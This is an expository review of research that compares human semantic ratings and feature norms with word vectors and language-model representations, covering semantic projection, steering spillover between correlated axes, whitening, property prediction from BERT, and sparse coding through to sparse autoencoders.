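*Checking and bootstrapping lexical norms by means of word similarity indexes* (Bestgen and Vincze, 2012) estimated a word's rating from the known ratings of words with similar LSA vectors. For valence, the estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.71. *Reproducing affective norms with lexical co-occurrence statistics* (Recchia and Louwerse) predicted valence, arousal and dominance.

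*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) used norms for 13,915 words to fit separate directions in GloVe's vector space for valence, dominance and arousal. The correlations were 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. However, the valence and dominance directions were hard to tell apart, as the positions of 27 emotions along the two correlated at 0.96.

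### One axis per property

The cosine between two word vectors combines every kind of similarity in one number. People can judge each kind separately, and they rate dolphins and alligators as similar in size but not in danger. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) recovered such judgments from GloVe by drawing a line from *small* to *big*, or from *safe* to *dangerous*, and finding where each word falls along it.

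As a made-up example with two coordinates, suppose *small* is (1, 3) and *big* is (3, 3). Subtracting *small* from *big* gives (2, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives the size axis, (1, 0). If *safe* is (1, 1) and *dangerous* is (4, 5), the difference is (3, 4) and the danger axis is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an animal's vector with an axis gives its position on that axis. If *alligator* is (5, 5), its danger score is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

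| Animal | Vector | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| dolphin | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| alligator | (5, 5) | 5 | 7 |

In the full space, the dolphin is exactly 5 units from both the alligator and the mouse. This distance combines differences in size and danger, but on the separate axes the dolphin matches the alligator in size and the mouse in danger.

*Small* and *big* share a second coordinate that has nothing to do with size, and taking the difference between them cancels it. Projecting onto *big* alone keeps that coordinate and gives the dolphin 3.5 and the alligator 7.1, as if the alligator were twice as large.

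Grand and colleagues chose three words for each end of a scale and averaged the nine differences between their vectors. They compared the results with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or sports by danger. The median correlation was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among the raters. The median fell to 0.18 when they used only the high end of each scale and to zero when they used only the low end.

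The results varied widely, from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. GloVe therefore represents many of these properties along simple axes, but not all of them.

*The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) built axes for gender, class and race by averaging differences between word vectors, such as *man* − *woman* and *he* − *she* for gender. It then compared the positions of 59 words on these axes, including foods, sports and occupations, with ratings from 398 Americans. Across four sets of word vectors, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, 0.40 to 0.60 for class and 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The vectors can match public opinion even when it is historically wrong. Both the raters and the vectors placed techno toward the white end of the race axis, although Black musicians in Detroit helped to create it.

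They also measured the angles between axes. Unrelated axes should be roughly perpendicular, so a clear departure from 90 degrees suggests that a culture links the two properties. They trained separate vectors on American books from each decade of the 20th century to track how the relation between gender and class changed.

### The same axes in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied this method to the fixed token vectors of language models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 models. Their human data came from a new survey of 1,750 Americans that reused 360 words from a semantic differential study of 1958. They kept the 301 words that are single tokens and 28 of the scales. Each axis is the average of ten antonym differences, scaled to equal length:

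$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{a_j^{+} - a_j^{-}}{\lVert a_j^{+} - a_j^{-}\rVert}.$$

On the scale from kind to cruel, for example, $a_j^{+}$ is the vector of *kind* or a similar word, and $a_j^{-}$ is the vector of its opposite.

The words' positions along these axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The range is similar for GloVe and word2vec, whose vectors are also fixed, so the finding was already known from word-vector models.

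They then looked for Osgood's factors using principal component analysis, which replaces the 28 scales with combinations of them, ordered by how much of the variance each explains. The first three components explained 40 to 55 percent of the variance, compared with the roughly 11 percent expected if the scales were uncorrelated.

The first component was clearly evaluation, and the third was roughly activity. The second was something like vibrancy rather than potency, with *plain* and *slow* at one end and *spicy* and *fiery* at the other. The models therefore reproduce the finding that a few dimensions account for much of the variation, though the dimensions are not exactly the same.

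Three dimensions can summarize the 28 scales without summarizing the meanings of words in general, because the scales are a small selection and many of them involve approval or disapproval. This is compatible with the study of gender and class, in which the largest component of a word2vec space held only 3.65 percent of its variance. That figure describes everything the word vectors contain, including grammar and topic.

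In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), Kozlowski and Boutyline moved on to activations from the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model four prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. Across all 360 words and 32 scales, every correlation with the human ratings was above 0.3, and the strongest were above 0.8. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

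The first three components of the words' positions accounted for more than 70 percent of the variance. The choice of words might explain part of this, so Kozlowski and Boutyline also analyzed the axes without projecting any words onto them. Three components still accounted for over 45 percent of the variance in the small model and over 33 percent in the large one, compared with about 9 percent for perpendicular axes. Again, only the first component closely matched its human counterpart. The other two matched only after a rotation that mixed the components to make the human and model sets agree as closely as possible.

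Earlier work found this structure in surveys and word counts, and these results show that it persists in activations several layers into a model. They don't show how much those layers improve on word vectors, because neither study tested GloVe or word2vec on the same words and scales.

### Changing one scale by steering another

If two axes are not perpendicular, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. In the example with animals, the size and danger axes have a cosine of 0.6. Adding 2 units of size to *dolphin* changes its vector from (5, 0) to (7, 0), and its danger score rises from 3 to 4.2. In general, for axes $f$ and $g$ of length 1,

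$$(w + \alpha f)\cdot g = w \cdot g + \alpha \cos(f,g).$$

This arithmetic holds for any vectors, including LSA's, but it doesn't show whether a language model's answers change in the same way. Both studies tested that by steering the model.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline prompted the models to choose whether a word such as *winter* was more associated with *kind* or with *cruel*, and recorded the probability of each answer. They then shifted the word's vector in the token table along a different axis, such as the one from ugly to beautiful, and repeated the prompt. The size of the change in probability was proportional to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest model, the average change was about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes.

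Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship when they changed activations in a middle layer. They added a vector one third as long as the activation, and only at the tokens of the word in question, so it could affect the answer only through what the model computed about the word.

The spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. However, steering also had only about a tenth as much effect on the intended scale in that model, so the weaker spillover is not evidence that larger models keep these properties more separate.

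This result has no earlier counterpart, because a table of word vectors can't generate answers to questions. Unlike the correlations with ratings, it also shows that positions along these axes affect the model's output.

### Whether features are separate units

Interpretability researchers often treat features as separately adjustable. In the usual account of superposition, the overlap between feature directions is interference that the model can function with. If so, the overlaps should be small and have little to do with meaning.

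In a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, the axes for many pairs of rating scales overlapped, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, which is a lot for a space with thousands of dimensions. Pairs with higher cosines also tended to have higher correlations in the human survey (r = 0.76). Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued in 1986 that overlap between related concepts is useful because what a network learns about one carries over to the others.

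The features could still be perpendicular at a more basic level. Suppose the axis from cruel to kind is (2, 1) and the axis from ugly to beautiful is (2, −1), where the first coordinate is general goodness and the second is whatever distinguishes kindness from beauty. The two axes have a cosine of 0.6, although the coordinates are perpendicular. A method that splits the axes into basic parts might recover goodness as one feature and the second coordinate as another.

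The evidence counts against treating *kind* or *beautiful* as an independent unit, but not against independent units in general. Whether or not such units exist, an engineer who steers a model by adding a direction for kindness should expect the model's judgments of beauty to change too, and can estimate by how much from the cosine between the two directions.

### Making the axes perpendicular

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, questioned whether ordinary angles between directions mean anything. A model's predictions depend only on dot products between its final activation $\lambda$ and the output vectors $\gamma$ of the possible next tokens. If we replace every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, the dot products and therefore the predictions stay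 the same, but the angles between concept directions can change completely.

Park and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the angles by a principle: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be perpendicular. Gender and language are an example, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover every combination of the two. They also assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one such concept tells us nothing about its value on the other. From this they derived a family of suitable geometries and used the simplest, which amounts to multiplying each output vector by the inverse square root of the vocabulary's covariance matrix:

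$$g = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\gamma .$$

Statisticians call this whitening. Afterward, the vectors vary equally in all directions. In the example with kindness and beauty, if the first coordinate, goodness, has a standard deviation of 2 across the vocabulary and the second has a standard deviation of 1, whitening halves the first coordinate. The axes become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

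Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, mostly grammatical ones, in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. After whitening, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, still overlapped. They were surprised to find a similar but less clean pattern in ordinary angles, measured without whitening. Jiang and colleagues later suggested that this happens because gradient descent can itself favor solutions in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular by ordinary angles.

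The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost any two directions nearly perpendicular. It used code from a follow-up paper by Park's group to apply the same transformation to words for emotions. Words for joy should have fallen on the negative side of the sadness direction, but they clustered around zero. Categories made of random words, and output vectors from an untrained model, gave the same geometry as real categories. Near-perpendicular directions after whitening are therefore poor evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

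Whitening also makes the vectors match human ratings less closely. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline whitened the token vectors before building their axes, the average correlation fell by roughly 20 percent. The example suggests that this happens because people rating kindness respond partly to general goodness, and whitening shrinks that coordinate. The method's assumption is plausible for gender and language, but it fails for kindness and beauty, because whether people consider something kind helps predict whether they consider it beautiful.

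## Comparisons with the properties people list for concepts

In studies of feature norms, people list a concept's properties in their own words instead of rating words on scales that a researcher has chosen. Given the word *turtle*, they might write "has a shell", "swims" and "is a reptile". These short descriptions resemble the names that interpretability researchers give to features in language models. Researchers have tried to recover such properties from text since at least 2008.

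### From lists to a table

The most widely used English norms, which the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, cover 541 concrete nouns. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (Antal and de Almeida, 2026) describes how McRae's team collected them. About 725 people received booklets of 20 to 24 nouns, with ten blank lines per noun. The instructions encouraged them to describe what a thing looks like, what it is for, how it behaves and what kind of thing it is. Thirty people described each noun.

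McRae's team then merged different wordings, such as "used for transport" and "used for transportation", and split compound descriptions, so that "has four wheels" also counted as "has wheels". They kept a property only if at least five of the 30 people had listed it for that noun. This left 2,526 properties, averaging about 13 per noun.

The result is a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property, and each cell holds the number of people who listed that property for that concept. *Concepts and properties in word spaces* (Baroni and Lenci, 2008) gives the row for *car*, where the counts are 19 for "used for transportation" and "has wheels", 18 for "has 4 wheels", and 13 for "has doors" and "has an engine". The small table below, based on lists in *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning*, uses 1 for any property that passed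 the cutoff and 0 for the rest.

| | has wheels | used for transportation | has doors | has handlebars | is green | is crunchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **car** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **scooter** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **celery** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A table of concepts and the properties people list for them is much like a co-occurrence matrix, with people's lists in place of documents. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) applied LSA to such a table in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* to find properties that differ only in wording. "Is absorbent" and "does absorb" got similar vectors even if nobody listed both for the same concept, just as *human* and *user* did in the memo titles.

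A zero in the table often means only that too few people thought of the property. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, note that people list "has a long neck" for giraffes, swans and few other things, but most agree when asked that it is also true of ducks, beer bottles and cellos.

The cutoff and the choice of concepts matter too. Devereux and colleagues published every property that at least two people had listed, for 638 concepts. In their partly processed counts for *turtle*, 23 of 30 people listed "has a shell" but only four listed "has flippers", so a cutoff of five would have removed "has flippers". *Dandelion* was the only flower in McRae's norms, which made "is a flower" look unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues compared the two sets of norms on 415 shared concepts, using the same cutoff, and found that the number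 of properties per concept correlated at only 0.35. Since two groups of people differ this much, we shouldn't expect vectors to match either list perfectly.

### Properties from word counts

Baroni and Lenci compared McRae's norms with two models built from text. One, which resembles LSA, counts how often words occur within five words of each other and reduces the resulting table to 125 dimensions by singular value decomposition (SVD). This model answered about 91 percent of the TOEFL synonym questions correctly, compared with 64 percent for LSA in 1997.

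Baroni and Lenci first checked whether the dimensions of a word-vector model could serve as properties. The words with the highest values on the fifteenth dimension included *juice*, *dish* and *salad*, and those with the lowest included *police*, *road* and *drive*. Other dimensions also covered broad topics, often two unrelated ones at once. Baroni and Lenci wrote that this confirmed the fairly common view that single dimensions are hard to interpret, so researchers knew of this problem in word-vector models well before they met it in language models.

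They therefore treated a word's nearest neighbors as its properties. Their other model, StruDEL, counts how many *different* phrases connect a concept to a possible property. "Year of the tiger" is common, but it is the only phrase in their corpus that connects "year" and "tiger". Tigers and tails are connected by "tail of the tiger", "tigers have tails", "tigers with tails" and more, which suggests a real relation. The top five properties for *car* were as follows.

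| Source | Top five for *car* |
|---|---|
| People (McRae's norms) | used for transportation, has wheels, has 4 wheels, has doors, has an engine |
| StruDEL | drive, driver, park, road, garage |
| Neighbors in the SVD model | van, driver, vehicle, park, motorist |

People listed a car's parts and purpose, while the text models mostly found the people, places and actions that go with cars. Writers probably have little reason to mention that a car has doors.

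In preliminary tests, the overlap between the human and text-based lists never exceeded 21 percent. Some of the mismatch was only in wording, as when one list had *noisy* for a helicopter and another had *loud*. Baroni and Lenci therefore sorted the properties of 44 nouns into types, such as parts, functions and locations, and compared how often each type occurred. They measured the difference with a chi-squared value, which is lower for more similar lists. The value was 431 between people and the SVD model and 208 between people and StruDEL. Two human sources also differed, with a value of 144 between McRae's norms and labels that players of an online game typed for pictures.

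### Properties that word vectors miss

Later studies trained a classifier to predict properties from word vectors. In *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, Lucy and Gauthier (2017) cite a 2015 finding by Rubinstein and colleagues that word vectors predict taxonomic properties (what kind of thing something is) better than attributive ones (its qualities). Lucy and Gauthier asked whether vectors also do worse on perceptual properties, which people know through the senses.

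They used the norms of Devereux and colleagues, one set of word2vec vectors and two sets of GloVe vectors. For every property that belonged to at least five concepts, they trained a logistic regression to predict which concepts have it. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of true cases found, and is 100 percent when the predictions are perfect.

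Taxonomic and functional properties scored higher than perceptual ones in two of the three sets of word vectors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in medians was 8 to 24 points for the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and 7 to 21 points for word2vec. For the GloVe vectors trained on only 6 billion words, it was −1 to 16 points, because these vectors also scored poorly on functional properties.

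Results varied widely within each type of property. The larger GloVe set did fairly well on "is juicy" and "has whiskers" but poorly on "is chewy", "is triangular" and "has a string". Among taxonomic properties, it did well on "is seafood" and poorly on "is a vessel".

Word2vec and GloVe had trouble with many of the same properties, and their scores correlated at 0.83. Lucy and Gauthier could not tell whether the norms were too noisy for these properties or whether text contains too little information about them. How closely a property matches a category may also matter. Words for seafood occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors, but almost any kind of thing can be triangular.

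Lucy and Gauthier found the gaps worrying for language models in general, since any knowledge the models have about concepts "ought to be in their word embeddings." But Llama-2's input embeddings predicted the coordinates of places about as well as GloVe did, and the model's layers added most of the precision. This suggests that a property missing from the input embeddings may still appear in later layers.

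### Hot ovens and cold ovens

In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) used McRae's norms to test the output of nine versions of recent language models. They picked 12 pairs of opposite properties, such as hot and cold, with a median of 17 concepts per pair. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to sentences such as "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold".

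These probabilities separated the concepts well in all nine versions, so the models encode at least some information about sensory properties. The test was meant to validate a measure of stereotypes and did not include word vectors. GloVe can also place animals on an axis from *small* to *big*, so this result at most extends an earlier one.

The test is also fairly easy, because the model only has to choose between two opposites. It can't show whether models now capture properties such as "has a string" and "is triangular", which have no natural opposite.

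### Predicting nonsense from BERT

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier's ability to predict a property such as "has wings" from a word's vector shows that the vector contains that information. It did this by checking whether a classifier could also predict nonsense from the vectors.

Their vectors came from BERT's input table. They predicted three sets of norms: McRae's, a larger set of 4,436 concepts by Buchanan and colleagues, and a set by Binder and colleagues. Instead of lists, the Binder norms contain ratings of 534 concepts on each of 62 properties, such as taste and brightness.

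Herasimchyk and colleagues mainly used partial least squares regression, which compresses the vectors to a few dimensions and predicts all properties from those. A small neural network gave nearly the same results. They trained on nine tenths of the concepts and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested every concept.

For the two sets of lists, they used F1 to compare the ten properties with the highest predicted values to the true ones. If a concept has 13 properties and three of the ten guesses are right, F1 is 2 × 3 / (10 + 13), or 0.26. For the Binder ratings, they used the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

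| What they predicted, and from what | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real norms, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real norms, from the norms themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled properties, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the second row, F1 is only 0.27 for McRae's norms, even though the input already contains every answer. This is because the norms are so sparse. Their 7,259 entries fill about half a percent of the table's cells, and 67 percent of the properties belong to only one concept each. Suppose *kangaroo* is the only concept with "has a pouch". When *kangaroo* is in the test set, no concept in the training set has a pouch, so the regression learns to predict that nothing does. It will be wrong about the kangaroo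 even if the input includes "has a pouch".

Properties of this kind make up nearly a quarter of the entries in McRae's table, so they can't account for the whole shortfall. Much of the rest probably comes from compression, since the regression has to predict 2,526 properties from 25 dimensions. Adding dimensions doesn't help. With 300, F1 rose to 0.79 on the training concepts but was 0.24 on new ones, because the regression had mostly memorized the training data.

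Perfect information about the listed properties would raise BERT's score only from 0.25 to the ceiling of 0.27, so the test can barely distinguish vectors that contain a great deal about those properties from vectors that contain a moderate amount. BERT's score therefore doesn't show that its vectors contain nearly everything people listed.

Herasimchyk and colleagues created the shuffled properties by giving each concept as many properties as before, but picking them at random. BERT can't contain information about random assignments, yet the regression still reached an F1 of 0.10. It must have used some regularity in the table itself, probably that some properties are more common than others. A fair baseline for the real norms is therefore 0.10, not zero. F1 for the real norms is still two and a half times as high, so BERT's vectors do contribute some information.

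In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the categories in McRae's norms. A raven, for example, might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A large drop was unlikely because the raven keeps its wings and all its other properties, though Herasimchyk and colleagues consider the result surprising for such basic knowledge. The test does show that a good score is possible even with absurd categories.

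The Binder norms are not sparse, but they have another problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the two words, such as 3 for *sun* and *bright*. The predictions correlated with these numbers about as well as with the real ratings. The researchers suspect that ties inflate the correlation. A regression could also do well by predicting roughly the same ranking for every word. For *sun*, the differences for *taste* and *bright* are 2 and 3, and for *raven* they are 0 and 1, so *bright* ranks above *taste* for both words. The correlation of 0.74 for the real ratings may partly reflect such shared rankings too.

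### Why neighbors are enough

Herasimchyk and colleagues then measured whether the predictions preserve which concepts are similar. For each concept, they found the ten nearest neighbors by predicted properties and counted how many were also among the ten nearest by true properties. The share was 37 percent for McRae's norms and 56 percent for Binder's, compared with 19 percent for shuffled properties in both sets. The word-length numbers, which had looked as predictable as the real Binder ratings, reached only 30 percent. By this measure, BERT's vectors clearly share some information with the norms about which concepts are similar.

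Similarity between word vectors can be enough to predict a property correctly, even if nothing in the vectors is specifically about that property. Suppose the vector for *raven* is close to those for *crow* and *sparrow* because the three words occur in similar texts. A regression trained on *crow* and *sparrow* labeled "has wings" will predict wings for *raven* as well. It would do just as well with an invented property, "is blick", assigned to every bird.

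The same problem arose with latitude, because knowing the country was enough to predict latitude well. Similarly, knowing that something is a bird is enough to predict that it has wings, a beak and feathers. This may also be why word vectors do better on taxonomic properties than on others.

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that property prediction can't show which kinds of property a vector represents best. This casts some doubt on the results about perceptual properties, although Lucy and Gauthier avoided the most severe sparsity by leaving out rare properties and scoring each remaining property separately.

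A better test would use properties shared across categories. A researcher could train a probe for "has wings" on birds and other animals, then test whether it distinguishes airplanes from helicopters. Success would be evidence that the probe had detected something more specific than a category.

The vectors in BERT's input table are fixed, so these experiments don't show how activations from later layers would perform. But better vectors could not exceed the low limit on performance, because that limit comes from the norms and the method.

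### Norms that language models helped to complete

Norms would be less sparse if people checked every property against every concept, but that takes a huge number of judgments. Suresh and colleagues used language models to make these judgments. The researchers asked 50 people to list properties for 786 concepts, merged descriptions with nearly identical meanings, and kept a random sample of about 8,200 properties. This gave 6.4 million concept-property pairs.

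Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, judged every concept-property pair that people had not listed. If it answered "true", GPT-4o from OpenAI also judged the pair, and the property counted only if both models accepted it.

To check this method, Suresh and colleagues had people judge about 10,500 pairs, then scored the models against the 6,122 judgments that were unanimous. The two models together achieved a $d'$, a measure of how well true pairs are distinguished from false ones, above 3. Accepting 93 percent of the true pairs and 7 percent of the false ones would give a value of 3. The unanimous pairs were the easier cases, since people had disagreed about the other 40 percent or so.

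The completed norms have about 700 properties per concept, up from 20. Only 5 percent of the properties belong to a single concept, down from 78 percent. Some of the new entries must be wrong. If the models accepted even 2 percent of the false concept-property pairs, each concept would have about 150 false properties.

Suresh and colleagues then asked 31 students which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. The completed norms matched the majority answer on 86.2 percent of the 1,424 questions, while fastText vectors matched it on 60.4 percent.

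These percentages don't apply to similarity judgments in general. Suresh and colleagues chose questions on which the human-only and completed norms gave opposite answers, so the human-only norms could match the majority on at most 13.8 percent of them. The accordion, which is closer to the geyser in the human-only table, still illustrates how sparse norms fail. With so few properties per concept, most pairs of things share none, and a single chance overlap can decide which is closer.

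A fuller table would probably raise the ceiling that Herasimchyk and colleagues found, but language models filled in most of the table. If researchers used it to evaluate another language model, a good match might reflect errors that the models share, so people would still need to check a sample of the answers.

### Naming a feature

A search of recent preprints found no study that compares SAE features directly with feature norms. Researchers usually have a language model name the features instead. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), GPT-4o-mini annotated the features of a 12,288-feature SAE. One feature, named "Music Critical Reception", is active on summaries of song or album reviews, which typically cite "music critics".

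The name fits, but "the phrase *music critics*" might fit equally well. To decide between them, a researcher could test a sentence about album reviews that doesn't contain the phrase, and one that contains it but isn't about reviews.

Names taken from feature norms would have the same problem. If a feature is active on words for birds, then "has wings", "has a beak" and "lays eggs" all describe it well. The norms could at least help to find words that fit some of these names but not others. For example, "turtle" fits "lays eggs" but not "has wings", and the reverse is true of "airplane".

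Even if the label "lays eggs" passes every such test, it only describes when the feature is active. The model might not use the feature when it answers questions about eggs. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the model's answers about eggs change while its answers about wings stay the same.

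## Sparse decompositions of word vectors and of model activations

To build an axis for size or danger, someone has to choose that property in advance. In sparse decomposition, a program receives only the vectors and looks for a set of directions such that each vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. People then try to name the directions. From 2023 on, SAEs made this the best-known method of feature interpretability, but researchers had been doing much the same with word vectors for over a decade.

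### Rotating the axes

Word2vec's training doesn't favor any particular rotation of the vectors, so a method for finding interpretable axes needs another criterion for choosing a rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) bases this choice on how the words are distributed along each axis.

Suppose one direction stands for cars. Most words have a value near zero on it, and a few, such as *ferrari*, have a very large one. Another direction stands for Italy and has the same lopsided pattern. Any direction between the two mixes their values, and a mixture of independent quantities is closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves. ICA first whitens the vectors, then rotates the axes to make the values along each as far from a bell curve as possible.

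Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. The top words on one axis included *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*. *Ferrari* had high values on the axes for cars and Italy, and *kurosawa*, a film director's name, had high values on the axes for film and Japan.

They also ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for seven languages and found many of the same axes in each, such as first names, ships and plants. To measure the agreement, they paired the axes of English with those of another language and found the nearest foreign vector to each English word. That vector was the correct translation 19 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for principal components and 85 percent for a map trained on translations. The axes of fastText also matched those of BERT well, so some of the main components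 of a transformer's activations already exist in static vectors.

Some of this work is older than word2vec. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1989, when Ritter and Kohonen looked for groups of related words in compressed co-occurrence counts. Honkela and colleagues applied ICA to word counts in 2003. Researchers in the LSA period therefore already knew that word counts contain components people can name.

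ICA can't find more components than the vectors have dimensions. If a 300-dimensional space holds thousands of topics as overlapping directions, no rotation will separate them.

### One loss function in several versions

Sparse coding removes that limit. It rewrites each vector $x_i$ as $D a_i$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and the code $a_i$ holds the amount of each. There can be more directions than dimensions. The standard version minimizes

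$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the code.

If the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, each entry can be solved for separately. The best nonnegative value for an entry is $\max(0,\ c - \lambda/2)$, where $c$ is the dot product of the vector with that entry's direction. This penalty therefore produces a zero whenever $c$ is at most $\lambda/2$, and otherwise makes the entry smaller than $c$ by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, dot products of 0.9, 0.15 and 0.1 become entries of 0.7, 0 and 0.

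In 2012, Murphy and colleagues applied a non-negative form of this method to vectors derived from PMI values, and called the result non-negative sparse embedding. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding to word vectors that had already been trained. It turned the 300 coordinates of GloVe into 3,000, of which 91 percent were zero. Its loss has an extra term, $\tau\lVert D\rVert^2$, which keeps the directions short. Without a limit like this, training could lower the L1 penalty by making the directions longer and the codes smaller, without making the codes any sparser.

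In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) replaced the penalty with a limit of five nonzero entries per word. They used about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse.

All of these methods search for the best code for each word separately. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) instead trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the code in a single step. This network is a sparse autoencoder in today's sense of the term. It turned the GloVe or word2vec vector for each of 15,000 words into a code with 1,000 entries between 0 and 1.

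SPINE's loss has two sparsity terms in place of the L1 penalty. If $z_h$ is an entry of the code and $\rho_h$ is its average over all words, the terms are

$$\sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - 0.15)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_h z_h(1-z_h),$$

with the second averaged over words. The first discourages any entry from averaging more than 0.15. But an entry could meet this target by being 0.15 for every word, which would make it impossible to name. For 100 words, that would add up to 12.75 in the second term. An entry that is 1 for 15 words and 0 for the other 85 has the same average and adds nothing.

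Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and got less coherent dimensions at the same reconstruction error. They noted that the L1 penalty depends only on total activation, so it is the same whether one dimension is active for all the words and another for none, or each is active for half of them.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) brought back the L1 penalty in the SAEs they trained on a small transformer. As before, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into the code $z = f(W_e x + b_e)$, and the decoder rebuilds it as $\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$. In the simplest case, $f$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, and they have length 1, which serves the same purpose as Faruqui and colleagues' extra term.

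The encoder is closely related to sparse coding. Suppose the directions are perpendicular, $b_d$ is zero, the rows of $W_e$ are the directions themselves, and every entry of $b_e$ is $-\lambda/2$. The encoder then computes $\max(0,\ c - \lambda/2)$, which is the exact sparse coding solution given above. When the directions are not perpendicular, the encoder's single step only approximates the solution, but it is faster because it can process billions of activations without solving a new optimization problem for each.

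Many later SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest entries, which amounts to Arora and colleagues' rule with an encoder.

| Method | Input | What makes the code sparse | Negative entries | How it finds the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative sparse embedding, 2012 | Word counts | L1 penalty | No | Separate search for each word |
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | Word vectors | L1 penalty | Only in one version | Separate search for each word |
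| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Word vectors | At most five nonzero entries | Allowed, but rare | Separate search for each word |
| SPINE, 2017 | Word vectors | Limits on average and intermediate values | No | Encoder |
| SAEs, 2023 onward | Activations | L1 penalty or fixed number of entries | No | Encoder |

Researchers had therefore already applied both the objective and the encoder to word vectors. The objective came from sparse coding, which neuroscientists had developed in the 1990s to study vision. Subramanian and colleagues ended their paper with plans to impose sparsity on the hidden layers of more sophisticated networks.

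### An ambiguous word as a sum of its senses

*Tie* can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora and colleagues argued that the word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word.

Their proof uses a simple model of text, in which the topic drifts slowly and a word is more likely the closer its vector is to the current topic. Under this model, a word's vector is the average of the vectors around it, apart from a linear map that is the same for all words. If 60 percent of the occurrences of *tie* are about clothing, 30 percent about matches and 10 percent about cables (the numbers are made up), these occurrences contribute to the average in the same proportions:

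$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.6\,v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{match}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{cable}} .$$

To test this, Arora and colleagues created words with two known senses. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both members of each pair with a single new token throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for that token. With ten pairs, the average cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

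Recovering the senses from the sum is harder. Suppose the clothing vector is (1, 0), the match vector is (0, 1) and the cable vector is (−0.6, −0.8). The formula gives (0.54, 0.22) for *tie*. But 0.54 of clothing and 0.22 of match, with no cable, give the same vector, so we can't tell from the vector for *tie* alone which combination is right.

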